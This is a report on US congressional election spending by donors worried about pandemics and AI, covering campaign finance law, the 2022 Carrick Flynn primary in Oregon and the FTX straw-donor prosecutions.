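# Electoral spending by donors concerned about AI and catastrophic risk, 2022–2026

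## Who the donors are and how American law lets them spend

Since 2022, donors who fear engineered pandemics, advanced artificial intelligence (AI) or other catastrophes have spent heavily on elections to the United States Congress. Sam Bankman-Fried, then a cryptocurrency billionaire, paid for the first large campaigns, whose stated cause was pandemic prevention. By the 2026 midterms, the focus of the spending had shifted to AI. Groups that want stricter rules for AI companies now spend against Leading the Future, a network that opposes strict state AI laws and says it wants one national framework.

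The first group of donors shares a concern about catastrophic risk, the chance of an event that kills very many people or ends civilisation. Most Americans who give to politics are mainly concerned with other issues, so this group's ideas need explaining before its spending.

### The ideas behind the money

Many of these donors belong to effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to use evidence and calculation to find where money and work do the most good. Its early members mostly compared health charities by how many lives a given sum would save. This led some of them to ask whether preventing a disaster might save more people per dollar than treating a disease.

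Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority of our time. If humanity survives, the people still to be born may vastly outnumber everyone alive today, and extinction would prevent all of them from living. Longtermists will therefore spend a lot to reduce the chance of extinction even slightly. But people can worry about AI without accepting longtermism. If a technology had a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing everyone now alive, ordinary prudence would be reason enough to regulate it.

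AI safety covers both the technical work of making AI systems behave as their makers intend and the policy work of stopping companies from releasing systems that nobody can control. AI safety donors are people and groups who make political donations mainly because they think advanced AI could cause a catastrophe.

Donors who could fund laboratories and think tanks turn to elections mostly because they want laws. A research grant cannot oblige a company to test a model before release or make Congress pay for pandemic surveillance every year. The donors also think that few legislators care about either subject, since hardly any voters choose a candidate over it and members of Congress who work on it gain little support at home.

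The donors infer from that neglect that one committed legislator could matter a great deal. A legislator can draft bills, seek a seat on the relevant committee, question officials in hearings and add a provision to a larger bill that has to pass. Colleagues with no view of their own may defer to the one member who has studied the issue. But a new House member has one vote in 435, no seniority and no control over what reaches the floor. The argument therefore depends on influence over colleagues, which is much harder to observe than a vote.

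### An earlier precedent: Dustin Moskovitz

Dustin Moskovitz, another very rich effective altruist, spent on elections before Bankman-Fried did. Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna, supply most of the money behind Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), the largest funder of effective altruist causes. According to PBS, his only federal campaign contribution before 2016 was $5,200 in 2013 to Sean Eldridge, a Democrat married to another Facebook co-founder.

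In September 2016 he announced that the couple would give $20 million to help defeat Donald Trump, which CNN (2016) estimated made him the third-largest donor of that campaign. Two super PACs, committees that may raise and spend without limit, would get $5 million each: For Our Future and the League of Conservation Voters Victory Fund. HuffPost reported that the rest would go to the Clinton campaign, the Democratic Party, other political groups and some unnamed nonpartisan turnout organisations.

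A second pledge of $15 million brought the announced total to $35 million. The Forward's *Facebook Co-Founder Dustin Moskovitz Gives $35M to Hillary Clinton and Demcrats* gives that figure, citing a report by Politico. Inside Philanthropy's *Nine Wealthy Donors Who Were Major Players in the Most Expensive Election* (2020) puts the couple's 2016 spending for Clinton and the Democrats at over $24 million. Donations to the turnout groups may explain part of the gap, because those groups' income does not normally appear in federal election filings.

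In 2020 Moskovitz concentrated his money on Future Forward, a committee supporting Joe Biden, giving it at least $22 million between the start of September and 15 October. That was a third of the $66 million the committee took in during those 45 days, according to Fox Business' *Facebook co-founder helps bankroll Silicon Valley anti-Trump ad blitz*, which used figures due to be filed with the Federal Election Commission (FEC), the agency that administers campaign finance law. FactCheck.org's profile of the committee, *Future Forward USA PAC (FF PAC)* (2022), gives its total 2020 spending as $150.8 million. Inside Philanthropy's estimate for the couple's last months of giving in 2020 is roughly the same as for 2016, but it was published a week after election day, before committees had filed their final reports, so the true sum may well be higher.

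Moskovitz gave in 2016 to defeat Trump, not because of pandemics or AI, but his giving set a precedent in its scale and reasoning. In his announcement that year, he admitted to reservations about using large sums to sway elections, but argued that doing as much good as possible meant using the tools available. Later donors with different aims have made much the same argument.

### The rulings that opened the way

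American law treats money given to a candidate differently from money spent independently to support one. The Supreme Court drew this distinction in *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976). It let Congress cap gifts to candidates, because a large gift can buy a favour, but held that the First Amendment protects what people spend independently on their own political speech.

In January 2010, *Citizens United v. FEC* extended the freedom to spend independently on elections to corporations and unions. That March, a federal appeals court in Washington ruled in *SpeechNow.org v. FEC* that Congress may not cap gifts to groups that only spend independently. The court reasoned that if independent spending does not corrupt, gifts that fund it cannot corrupt either. This ruling led to the super PAC. In 2014, *McCutcheon v. FEC* removed the limit on the total that one person could give to all candidates and parties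 together, but the limit for each recipient stayed.

In another ruling, *NRSC v. FEC*, the Supreme Court struck down the limits on what a party may spend in coordination with its own candidates on 30 June 2026, in the middle of the campaign. Those limits had been low for House races, between $65,300 and $130,600 in 2026. According to the FEC's *Supreme Court finds limits on coordinated party expenditures unconstitutional* (2026), the Court now accepts restrictions on campaign money only if they prevent corruption, defined as the exchange of a contribution for an official act, or the appearance of it, and no longer accepts "undue influence" as a reason. The justices split along ideological lines, as they had in 2014, according to OPB's *Supreme Court strikes down limits on political party spending* (2026). Lawyers for the Democratic Party had defended the limits, arguing that the potential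 for corruption was obvious.

The ruling probably changes little in 2026 for AI safety donors or for donors on the other side. The old limits applied to general elections, and much of these donors' money goes into primaries. A person may give $44,300 a year to each of a party's three national committees, but the party chooses where to spend it, and any gift earmarked for one candidate counts against the ordinary limit for that candidate. *Supreme Court Decision in National Republican Senatorial Committee v. Federal Election Commission* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Covington, predicts that super PACs may become relatively less important as parties gain strength. The ruling does not change the caps on gifts to candidates, and outside groups still may not coordinate with campaigns.

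The Court's narrow idea of corruption matters more in the long run. A donor who spends money to elect a candidate already worried about AI has not bought an official act, and neither has a donor who backs a candidate already hostile to state AI laws. The Court treats the spending of both donors as speech rather than corruption.

### One donor, $1 million

In the spring of 2026, a donor with $1 million who wanted to support one House candidate could give to the candidate's campaign, a super PAC or a non-profit advocacy group.

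**The campaign.** Donations made directly to a candidate's campaign are known as hard money. An individual may give a candidate $3,500 per election in 2025–26, according to the FEC's *Contribution limits*, and the primary and general election count separately. A donor with $1 million can therefore give one candidate $7,000, or 0.7 per cent of her money. In the 2022 cycle the limit was $2,900 per election, or $5,800 in total, according to the FEC's *Contribution Limits for 2021–2022*. She can give both halves before the primary, but a candidate who loses it must refund or reassign the general-election half within 60 days. She would need about 143 candidates to spend the whole million as hard money.

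Direct donations are small, but they are worth more to a candidate than the same sum spent by outsiders, because the campaign decides how to use them and broadcasters must sell candidates advertising time at their lowest commercial rate. They are also the most visible political money. The campaign must publish the name, address, occupation and employer of anyone who gives more than $200 over the election cycle, and in the last weeks before a vote it must report each gift of $1,000 or more within 48 hours. Donors may not get around the cap by paying friends to give in their own names. Such friends are known as straw donors, and straw donations figured in the prosecutions that followed the collapse of FTX, Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange.

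She can give the full $1 million to a **super PAC** in one cheque. The committee may spend all of it on advertisements urging voters to elect her candidate or defeat a rival. This is legally called an independent expenditure, and it is allowed only if the committee stays independent of the candidate. The committee may not give the candidate anything. It also may not spend "in concert or cooperation with, or at the request or suggestion of" a candidate, a campaign or a party, according to the FEC page *Super PACs and Other Independent Expenditure Filers*. Foreign nationals and federal contractors may not contribute, though Covington's lawyers think the courts may not uphold the contractor ban for super PACs much longer.

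In practice, campaigns and super PACs can get around the rules that separate them. Eric Petry of the Brennan Center, a policy institute that favours tighter rules, describes two examples from the 2026 Texas Senate primaries in *Money in Politics Roundup* (2026). Two Democratic candidates reportedly posted strategies on their websites, where friendly super PACs could read them. Two Republicans set up joint fundraising committees that split each donation between the campaign and the super PACs supporting it, an arrangement the FEC made legal in 2024. At the time of the June ruling, the FEC lacked the quorum it needs to issue binding regulations, so it could not tighten the rules.

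A super PAC must disclose both its spending and its donors, but on different timetables. According to the FEC's *Independent expenditures*, it must report spending within 48 hours once it has spent $10,000 on a race, and within 24 hours for sums of $1,000 or more in the last 20 days before the election. It doesn't have to name its donors until its next regular report.

A **501(c)(4) group** is a non-profit advocacy organisation, named for a section of the tax code. She can again give the full million. The group may do some election work if that is not its main activity, but it may not contribute to a federal candidate's campaign. If it buys election advertisements itself, it must report the spending under similar 48-hour and 24-hour rules, set out in the FEC's *48-hour reports for independent expenditure filers* and *24-hour reports for independent expenditure filers*. It usually does not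 have to name its donors, but it may have to name a donor who earmarks a gift for election advertising.

The group can also pass her money to a super PAC, which must then report the non-profit as its donor. Campaigners call political spending dark money when its original donors are not disclosed to the public. Petry puts it at $1.9 billion or more in federal races in 2024, nearly double the record set in 2020. Public First Action, the 501(c)(4) at the centre of the network that favours stricter AI rules, passes money to its allied super PACs in this way. Leading the Future is a super PAC and names its donors, though it also funds a non-profit that does not. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* counted the contrast between the two groups against the safety side.

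### How the calendar hides a name

Even a donor who gives openly to a super PAC can stay unknown until after the vote. Super PACs that file quarterly must also file a pre-election report, on the same schedule as candidates' committees. According to PolicyRisk's summary of the statute, candidates' committees must file this report 12 days before the vote and include money received up to 20 days before it. For a primary on 19 May, the report would therefore cover only donations received by 29 April.

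Our donor sends her $1 million on 30 April. The super PAC starts advertising on 2 May and reports the expense within a day. That public report gives the sum, the candidate it favours and the committee's name, which may be something like Citizens for a Better District. The primary is on 19 May, but the donor's name doesn't appear until the next quarterly report, due on 15 July, 57 days later. If the committee had chosen to file monthly, it would have named her on 20 May, a day after the vote. If she had given through a 501(c)(4), the July report would show only the non-profit.

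This happened in Oregon in 2022, in the first big race this report covers. A super PAC called Justice Unites Us reported an $846,000 expenditure in April but did not have to name the source of the money until 20 May, days after the primary. The money came from Bankman-Fried's own super PAC, as reported in Willamette Week's *Three Political Action Committees Supporting Democratic Candidate Carrick Flynn*.

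In 2026 Public First Action sent $2 million to the Latino Victory Fund, an established super PAC. The fund spent $1 million on advertisements for Manny Rutinel, a House candidate in Colorado, and $1 million against his opponent. Neither group announced the transfer before Rutinel won his primary, according to Transformer's *An AI safety group hid its election spending through a Latino-focused PAC*. The arrangement was legal. Public First's spokesman confirmed the payment and said the fund had chosen the advertisements itself.

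Groups unconnected to AI have also timed their spending so that their donors are disclosed only after the vote. The Intercept (2026), in an article on the pro-Israel group AIPAC, reported that three Illinois super PACs, including Affordable Chicago Now, formed so late in the 2026 primaries that they did not have to disclose their donors until voting was over. In Kentucky, a new super PAC took $6.7 million from a three-day-old non-profit. An opinion piece by Mohapatra (2026) points out that the committee chose to file quarterly, and Petry confirms that primary voters did not learn who was behind the advertisements. In *Citizens United*, the Court upheld disclosure by eight votes to one because voters need to know who is speaking in order to judge what they hear, and disclosure in July cannot help people who voted in May do that.

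### Why the primary so often decides

Most of these examples are primaries, the elections in which each party picks its nominee. In most House districts, one party's nominee is almost certain to win in November. When the sitting member retires from one of these safe seats, the nomination is open to any of that party's politicians, and the primary effectively decides who goes to Congress.

Primaries also suit donors with a lot of money and an unusual cause. Fewer people vote, so a campaign has fewer people to persuade. The candidates all belong to the same party, so voters can't choose by party as most do in a general election, and many know little about any of the candidates. In most states the candidate with the most votes wins, even with well under half of them. An unknown candidate with a large advertising budget therefore has a better chance in a primary than in November, at least in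 theory.

The advertisements rarely mention the donors' concern, because few primary voters share it. Before the Texas primary of March 2026, an affiliate of Leading the Future promoted the Republican Chris Gober as a "MAGA warrior". The Texas Tribune (2026) noted that the advertisement did not explicitly mention AI.

### Timeline

- **1976:** *Buckley v. Valeo* separates gifts to candidates from independent spending.
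- **January–March 2010:** *Citizens United* and *SpeechNow.org* clear the way for super PACs.
- **September 2016:** Moskovitz and Tuna pledge $20 million against Trump.
- **September–October 2020:** Moskovitz gives at least $22 million to Future Forward.
- **May 2022:** Carrick Flynn, Bankman-Fried's best-funded candidate, loses the Oregon primary.
- **November 2022:** FTX collapses.
- **2025:** Leading the Future begins work, with backers including OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman.
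- **March–June 2026:** Both AI networks spend in congressional primaries.
- **30 June 2026:** *NRSC v. FEC* ends limits on coordinated party spending.
- **3 November 2026:** Midterm elections.

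## The 2022 Oregon campaign: one donor and an unknown candidate

These donors first tried finding a candidate who already shared their concern and having one very rich donor pay to make him known to voters. In the spring of 2022, Sam Bankman-Fried's super PAC, Protect Our Future, spent more than $11 million on Carrick Flynn, a researcher who had never run for office, in the Democratic primary for a new House seat in Oregon. Flynn lost by about two to one.

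### The lobbying that came first

Bankman-Fried's younger brother Gabe, a former trader and congressional aide, ran Guarding Against Pandemics (GAP), a 501(c)(4) group founded in 2020. The group openly said that Sam was a major donor. According to InfluenceWatch, a website of the conservative Capital Research Center, GAP's main aim was to secure $30 billion that the Biden administration wanted to spend on containing future pandemics.

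By August 2021 Democrats in Congress were considering cutting $25 billion of the proposed $30 billion for pandemic prevention, according to Common Dreams' *'Stunning': Democrats Considering Major Cuts to Future Pandemic Preparedness* (2021). Gabe Bankman-Fried said that having to fight for the money after Covid "defies belief". According to The American Prospect, pandemic prevention had no organised voters behind it, so the money might slip unnoticed into a $3.5 trillion bill, but negotiators who needed to reduce the total would also cut it first. The bill that emerged contained nothing close to $30 billion for pandemic prevention, and Senator Joe Manchin blocked it anyway, according to a Puck article quoted on Election Law Blog.

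GAP then put $12 million into a California ballot measure to fund pandemic prevention by taxing the wealthy, though Californians did not vote on it that November. The brothers also tried to elect members of Congress who would take the lead on the issue. Gabe said in NBC News' *Brothers behind Democrats' 'crypto PAC' say they're actually pandemic-focused* that pandemic prevention had "millions of supporters and no champions".

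Campaign finance law required the brothers to split the work. GAP vetted and endorsed candidates from both parties. Protect Our Future, which Democratic operatives launched in January 2022, picked some of the Democrats on GAP's list and advertised for them. Its president, Michael Sadowsky, had been a strategist at GAP. The committee had raised $28 million by the end of June, including $23 million from Sam Bankman-Fried, according to FactCheck.org's profile *Protect Our Future PAC* (2022). Its first filing had obscured this by attributing $14 million to Prime Trust, a Nevada company, which then told Politico that the money was not its own, according to Election Law Blog.

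### Why Flynn

Flynn was 35 and had a life story that suited a campaign. He grew up poor in Vernonia, Oregon, and was homeless for a time after a flood destroyed his family's home. He attended the University of Oregon on a scholarship, then Yale Law School. He worked abroad for five years on legal and human rights issues, then studied the risks and benefits of advanced AI at the Center for the Governance of AI in Britain. He moved back to Oregon in 2020.

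He had also worked on pandemics since 2015, well before most people in politics thought about them. He helped write a plan that made it into a White House proposal, but Congress dropped it from the 2021 infrastructure bill. "It's insanity," he told VanderHart (2022) in *What does a crypto tycoon want with Oregon’s new congressional district?*, citing Congress's decision as a key reason for running.

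Flynn was also an insider in effective altruism, a small movement. MIT Technology Review's *Inside effective altruism* (2022) calls him its first political candidate. His wife had worked at the Centre for Effective Altruism at the same time as Sam Bankman-Fried, though on a different continent. His former boss at Oxford, Andrew Snyder-Beattie, was by then awarding biosecurity grants at Open Philanthropy. Flynn said he had never spoken to Bankman-Fried and could only guess at his reasons: "I think they just want this bio[security] thing as a win."

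That guess fits what the brothers said. Plenty of legislators would vote for pandemic money if someone else proposed it, but Flynn would have come to Congress to pursue it. The seat also had no incumbent, because Oregon had gained it after the 2020 census, and nine Democrats were running, which lowered the share of the vote needed to win the primary.

### What the money bought

The 6th District runs from Portland's south-western suburbs past Salem, the state capital, and west to the Coast Range. Flynn's strongest opponent was Andrea Salinas, a state representative with more than 90 endorsements. Flynn also faced Teresa Alonso Leon and Loretta Smith, who like Salinas were women of colour with records in public office; Kathleen Harder, a doctor; and Matt West and Cody Reynolds, two men with cryptocurrency fortunes.

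Protect Our Future was already spending heavily at the beginning of March. Its television, radio and mail advertisements presented Flynn as a friend to the elderly and a creator of jobs. In one, the mayor of Tualatin vouched for his work on the local economy, though the mayor told The Oregonian that the two had never met in person. Pandemics were well down the list of issues on Flynn's website, below technology jobs and universal health care. In March, West complained to the Federal Election Commission that the super PAC's advertisements showed it had special access to the campaign's footage, which would have been illegal coordination. Flynn's campaign denied it.

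By 25 April the committee had spent more than $7 million, which was more than all the other Democrats in the race had raised combined, including their own contributions to their campaigns.

On 11 April news broke that a second committee, House Majority PAC, had bought about $1 million of advertising for Flynn. The super PAC, which is close to Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, exists to defeat Republicans in November and does not normally take sides in primaries. Its only explanation was that supporting Flynn was a step towards a Democratic majority. Six of his opponents condemned the decision in a joint statement, and Oregon's Senator Jeff Merkley called it "flat-out wrong". The angriest reaction came from BOLD PAC, the campaign arm of the Congressional Hispanic Caucus, which was backing Salinas. BOLD PAC had given House Majority PAC more than $6 million since 2012 for use against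 Republicans, according to Daily Kos, a liberal website.

West's campaign manager suspected that "promises have been made". On 20 May, three days after the primary, a filing showed that Bankman-Fried had given House Majority PAC $6 million on 4 April, a week before the advertisements became public. The timing is consistent with a deal but does not prove one. Democrats feared losing the House that autumn, and Bankman-Fried, who had given $5 million to elect Biden, could have donated just to help them keep it. Daily Kos asked why he would pay $6 million for $1 million of advertising when he could have put another $1 million into his own committee, and concluded that he wanted to prove he could make a party institution do what he wanted. It seems at least as likely that he wanted the national party's backing, which his own committee could not provide, for a candidate local Democrats did not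 know.

The third committee was Justice Unites Us, which spent $846,000 of Protect Our Future's money on Flynn in April. It said it supported Asian Americans and Pacific Islanders in politics, but Flynn is white. Its first filing after the primary named a health care group, Protect Our Care, as the donor. Protect Our Care told Willamette Week that it knew nothing about the donation. Justice Unites Us corrected the filing on 24 May and called the error a typo.

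Protect Our Future began attacking Salinas in the last days of the campaign. By 13 May it had reported spending $813,000 on an advertisement against her, according to Willamette Week's *Crypto Billionaire’s Super PAC Goes Negative in Final Days*. A version on Facebook called her "a lobbyist for a corporation accused of driving up drug prices". Her campaign replied that she had never lobbied for a pharmaceutical company and had passed laws to lower drug prices, and it used the attack to raise money. The committee ultimately spent nearly $940,000 on the attack. By late July it had not spent against any other Democrat.

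Protect Our Future spent $10.5 million supporting Flynn and $940,000 opposing Salinas, for a total of about $11.4 million. Spending by the other two committees brings the total to more than $13 million, and spending by Flynn's own campaign brings it to about $14 million.

Salinas led Flynn by 41 per cent to 19 in early returns on 17 May, and he conceded before ten that night. Her share fell to between 36 and 38 per cent as the count went on, while his stayed at 18 or 19. Willamette Week's *A Crypto Billionaire’s Campaign Spending Achieved Little in Oregon* divided all the spending for each candidate by the votes received. Flynn's roughly 11,500 votes cost $1,217 each, compared with $101 for Salinas's and $41 for Loretta Smith's. Flynn, an unknown researcher, still finished ahead of a sitting state representative and a former county commissioner to take second place, which he could not have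 done without the advertising.

### Why he lost

The local explanation for Flynn's loss is that he was a poor candidate. He had voted in only two elections since turning 18. He never tried to meet the mayor of Salem, the district's largest city. He offended environmentalists, who matter in an Oregon Democratic primary, by attacking protections for the northern spotted owl and expressing sympathy for Timber Unity, a group that had blocked state climate legislation. His campaign had raised $830,000 by late April, nearly all of it from outside Oregon. On the EA Forum, effective altruism's main discussion site, a Democratic organiser from the district wrote that federal records showed fewer than ten donations to Flynn from Oregonians outside his family, against more than 750 for Salinas.

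Others blame the volume of advertising. The same organiser recalled seeing three Flynn advertisements in an hour of television and still meeting voters who could not say what he had done. West's campaign manager argued that so much spending turned the election into "a referendum on Carrick". It is hard to show that the advertisements drove voters away, since most voters had heard of Flynn only because of them. It is more plausible that the last few million dollars achieved very little, since viewers who had already seen his life story many times would learn nothing new from seeing it again.

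The crypto connection also hurt Flynn, but it can't explain his loss on its own. Opponents in other states tied Protect Our Future's candidates to crypto too, and most of those candidates won. They had records that voters could weigh against the accusation, while Flynn had none, so the source of his money became one of the few things people knew about him. The committee also spent at least five times as much on him as on anyone else it backed, which makes it impossible to separate the effect of the spending from the effect of the candidate himself.

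The anger of Hispanic Democrats and local rivals had the most measurable consequence. BOLD PAC responded to House Majority PAC's million dollars with its own campaign for Salinas, which had cost nearly $1.5 million by 13 May, about three times what Salinas's own campaign had spent by late April. BOLD PAC already supported her and might have spent something anyway, but House Majority PAC's support for Flynn probably brought his main opponent more money than it brought him. It also gave six rivals a common grievance, and they held a press conference about it. Grisales reported for NPR in *Bitter feuds and crypto ties* that Salinas said the decision "felt like a slap in the face". About 21 per cent of the district's residents are Hispanic, the largest share of any district in the state.

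Voters seem to have shifted toward Salinas late in the race. Some polls in May had her only about four points ahead, and she won by around 18. A draft Supreme Court opinion overturning *Roe v. Wade* leaked while she was running an advertisement about abortion rights. Protect Our Future responded with an advertisement about Flynn's late mother, who had to enter a care home against her will when she became pregnant. Willamette Week judged it confusing. The polls may have been inaccurate, and one came from Salinas's own campaign. But if voters did decide late, a legislator with a record on abortion had more to offer them than a well-funded newcomer.

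All of these causes probably contributed. The candidate's weakness mattered most because it made the others worse. A better-known politician would have needed less advertising, could have answered the crypto charge, and would have had local allies to defend him when the national money arrived.

### The argument on the EA Forum

Individual effective altruists had given too. In February Snyder-Beattie had urged forum members to donate, in a post titled "The best $5,800 I've ever donated (to pandemic prevention)", and several well-known members announced they had given the maximum. One post-mortem estimated the members' total at about $900,000. This was hard money, and some of it arrived before anyone knew a super PAC would spend millions. One donor said afterwards that he might not have given had he known.

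Complaints about how the forum discussed the race began well before the vote. An early reply to Snyder-Beattie advised people to think twice before posting, because local journalists might pick up their comments. Another member objected that community leaders would punish anyone who spoke badly of Flynn, and that the endorsement read like marketing. The member who had urged caution answered that he had only meant to ask for political tact, and the two cleared up part of the misunderstanding. Others doubted that a critic with solid arguments would suffer.

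One sceptic put Flynn's chance of winning at about 5 per cent, citing opponents with experience and endorsements, while supporters gave estimates between 20 and 50 per cent. After the loss, the author who had estimated the $900,000 wrote that few donors seemed to have asked how much an extra dollar would improve those chances. The author had seen well-reasoned doubts downvoted and poor arguments for Flynn upvoted, and pointed out that fear of punishment can silence people even if no punishment follows.

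Several replies argued that a single defeat does not show that a long shot was a bad bet, and that people who worked with political data had thought early donations worthwhile. This is a fair defense of the bet, but it doesn't answer the complaint that a community that prides itself on careful estimates had moved almost a million dollars with very little public estimating.

Another post-mortem, partly drafted before election day, was much more optimistic. It argued that finishing second out of nine was impressive given Flynn's many avoidable handicaps, and that a better-prepared effective altruist would settle in a district early, vote in every election and hold local office first. Its author guessed that more than 30 per cent of American effective altruists could have at least a one-in-five chance of reaching Congress if they worked at it, which was a very bold claim to draw from a heavy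 defeat. The post also noted that opponents had attacked Flynn over crypto and hardly mentioned effective altruism, and concluded that the movement's reputation had survived. *EA Shouldn't Try to Exercise Direct Political Power* replied that the race showed only that crypto was easier to attack.

The organiser from the district, by contrast, thought Flynn's donors would have done more for pandemic preparedness by taking the same money and effort to Salinas. She thought the campaign had lacked humility, and she did not believe Flynn's assumption that he could sway Congress as a new member with little experience of it. Salinas won the seat in November. Flynn had given $2,900 to her general election campaign, and the organiser reported that Salinas would welcome his advice on pandemic legislation.

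### The committee's other races

Willamette Week's *Where Else Sam Bankman-Fried Has Scattered His Cryptocurrency Fortune* found in May that every candidate Protect Our Future was backing except Flynn already had a legislative record. The table shows the races in which the group spent about $500,000 or more, with sums from NBC News' *Here are the races where Bankman-Fried's donations mattered most*.

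| District | Candidate | Spent | Primary | November |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oregon 6 | Carrick Flynn | $11.5m | Lost | – |
| Georgia 7 | Lucy McBath | almost $2m | Won | Won |
| Texas 30 | Jasmine Crockett | $1.4m | Won | Won |
| Michigan 13 | Adam Hollier | $1.1m | Lost | – |
| North Carolina 4 | Valerie Foushee | $1m | Won | Won |
| Ohio 11 | Shontel Brown | $1m | Won | Won |
| California 42 | Robert Garcia | $1m | Won | Won |
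| Kentucky 3 | Morgan McGarvey | $970,000 | Won | Won |
| Florida 10 | Maxwell Frost | $960,000 | Won | Won |
| New York 3 | Josh Lafazan | $710,000 | Lost | – |
| New York 22 | Francis Conole | $510,000 | Won | Lost |
| California 37 | Sydney Kamlager | $500,000 | Won | Won |
| Illinois 1 | Jonathan Jackson | $500,000 | Won | Won |

Ten of these thirteen candidates (77 per cent) won their primaries, but they received only about 42 per cent of the money the committee spent. About half went to Flynn, who lost.

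Even the victories are weak evidence that the money had an effect, because a committee that backs favourites will have a high win rate even if its advertising changes no votes. Many of these candidates were likely to win without the money. McBath and Brown were sitting members of Congress, although so was McBath's opponent, Carolyn Bourdeaux. Crockett had the support of the retiring incumbent and of Senators Bernie Sanders and Elizabeth Warren. A local newspaper had called Foushee the favourite of the party establishment. McGarvey led his party in the Kentucky senate and had raised more than anyone else in his race.

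Other groups claimed the same victories. DMFI PAC's *By the numbers* (2022), from a pro-Israel Democratic committee, listed Brown, Foushee, Garcia, Kamlager and McGarvey among the candidates it had helped to win, and reported that the committee had won more than 85 per cent of its primaries. CPC PAC (2022), the campaign arm of the Congressional Progressive Caucus, counted Crockett, Frost, Garcia, Jackson, Kamlager and Salinas among its successes. All three committees could count the Garcia and Kamlager victories in their win rates, though at most one of them can have decided each race, and perhaps none did.

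The money is more likely to have affected the race in Georgia, where two incumbents were competing for one seat. Bourdeaux thought it did. After FTX collapsed, she pointed out that although a politician can return a donation, nobody can refund a super PAC's advertisements, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2022). The advertisements gave McBath a real advantage, but Bourdeaux's complaint doesn't show that McBath would have lost without them.

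Most of the favourites also offered the cause less than Flynn did. In The Hill's *Mystery PAC backed by crypto billionaire wants to stop next COVID*, the committee's spokesman said they shared an interest in preparing for the next pandemic. McGarvey and Foushee had made it a key part of their platforms, and McBath had helped to secure money for the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, based near her district in Atlanta. These were respectable reasons to endorse them, but didn't make any of them the champion that Gabe Bankman-Fried said Congress lacked. A single conversation could decide the outcome of GAP's vetting. In Vermont, GAP liked Molly Gray's commitment to preparedness but lost enthusiasm for her after what it considered a poor Zoom call, according to Puck. Sam Bankman-Fried's aides went on to help her rival.

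Critics argued that crypto interests explained the choices instead. Bankman-Fried had given $2 million to GMI PAC, which campaigned openly for the industry, and its affiliate Web3 Forward also backed Crockett. A forum member later counted 16 of the committee's 27 candidates as friendly to crypto or in a position to influence its regulation. Readers replied that the figure meant little without a comparable one for other members of Congress. The strongest evidence for the brothers' account is their support for Flynn, since an industry lobbyist would be unlikely to spend half his budget on a pandemic researcher with no known position on crypto.

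The network was also active in state politics. The Intercept (2022) reported that Gabe Bankman-Fried had co-hosted a fundraiser for Alex Bores, who won his primary for the New York State Assembly that summer. In 2026 Bores ran for Congress in a race on which both AI networks spent money.

### How Guarding Against Pandemics ended

FTX collapsed in November 2022, days after the midterms, and prosecutors later showed that Bankman-Fried had funded his political spending with customers' money. Gabe Bankman-Fried stepped down as GAP's director the same month, according to InfluenceWatch. The lobbying group had also lost its main donor, and it had never obtained the $30 billion. In January 2023, at least nine candidates whom Protect Our Future had supported and GAP had endorsed took seats in the House.

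## FTX political donations: straw donors, prosecutions and the return of the money

Sam Bankman-Fried gave to Protect Our Future in his own name. Tens of millions of dollars more went to candidates and committees in the names of two of his executives, Nishad Singh and Ryan Salame. Federal prosecutors say all of this money came from Alameda Research, Bankman-Fried's trading firm, and ultimately from FTX customers. They believe the donations were the largest campaign finance offence ever.

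### From customers to campaigns

FTX promised customers that the dollars and cryptocurrency they deposited for trading remained theirs. *The Government's Sentencing Memorandum* (2024), filed by the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York in Bankman-Fried's case, describes two ways Alameda obtained these deposits. FTX told customers to wire their dollars to bank accounts that Alameda controlled, some of them in the name of North Dimension, a company with no business beyond its bank account. Bankman-Fried also had FTX's code altered so that Alameda could withdraw customers' money by running a negative balance on the exchange, with a $65 billion line of credit. FTX would have automatically closed out any ordinary client who fell that far into debt.

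The executives moved money for donations from Alameda to the personal account of Bankman-Fried, Singh or Salame, and then quickly on to a campaign. They recorded the transfers from Alameda as loans or expenses. Alameda also made real loans to its executives, but most of the transfers for donations had no written agreement, interest, collateral or repayment. Singh testified that Salame moved the money out of Singh's account as though Singh were the donor. The group arranged payments in a chat called "Donation Processing", and Bankman-Fried kept a spreadsheet of the gifts made under each of the three names.

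Salame pleaded guilty to the charges in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Information*, which lists the election laws involved. The table also includes the fraud that supplied the money.

| Step | Law broken |
|---|---|
| Alameda takes customers' deposits | Wire fraud |
| Singh or Salame gives Alameda's money to a candidate or a super PAC as his own | Ban on contributions in another person's name |
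| Alameda's money goes to a candidate or a joint fundraising committee | Ban on corporate contributions |
| Bankman-Fried uses a second name to give more to a candidate he has already supported | Limits on individual contributions |
| Campaigns unwittingly report the wrong donor to the FEC | Conspiracy to defraud the United States |

The ban on corporate contributions does not cover super PACs, so Alameda could legally have given one any sum under its own name if the money had been its own. Bankman-Fried's gifts to super PACs in his own name broke neither the corporate ban nor the straw-donor ban. The crime involved in funding Protect Our Future's advertisements for Carrick Flynn was the theft of the money.

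This distinction helps explain the prosecutors' totals, which they did not always use consistently. They counted more than 300 contributions, worth "tens of millions of dollars", that were unlawful because they involved a straw donor or corporate funds. Their figure of more than $100 million covers all the political donations that Alameda funded, to state and federal politicians and to political committees. However, in the opening pages of their memorandum they called the whole $100 million unlawful. Roll Call (2023) found a little over $71 million from FTX executives in campaign records for the two years before the 2022 midterms. Gifts to state politicians may account for part of the difference.

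### Why Bankman-Fried used two other names

Bankman-Fried wanted good relations with both parties. According to the prosecutors, he did not want to be known as a left-leaning partisan or publicly associated with Republicans. In a separate memorandum on Salame's sentence, the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York (2024) quotes a message from Salame to a confidant. Salame wrote that if you give to a Democrat, "no republicans will speak to you", and that Democrats react the same way if you give to a Republican. Bankman-Fried would therefore route money through Salame.

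Salame became the donor to Republicans, and Singh the donor to causes on the left. A political consultant told one of the executives that being the "center left face of our spending" would mean giving to a lot of "woke" causes "for transactional purposes", according to the indictment quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Sam Bankman-Fried prosecutors allege plot to shape crypto policy* (2023). The newspaper matched the passage to Singh's $1.1 million gift to the LGBTQ Victory Fund Federal PAC in July 2022.

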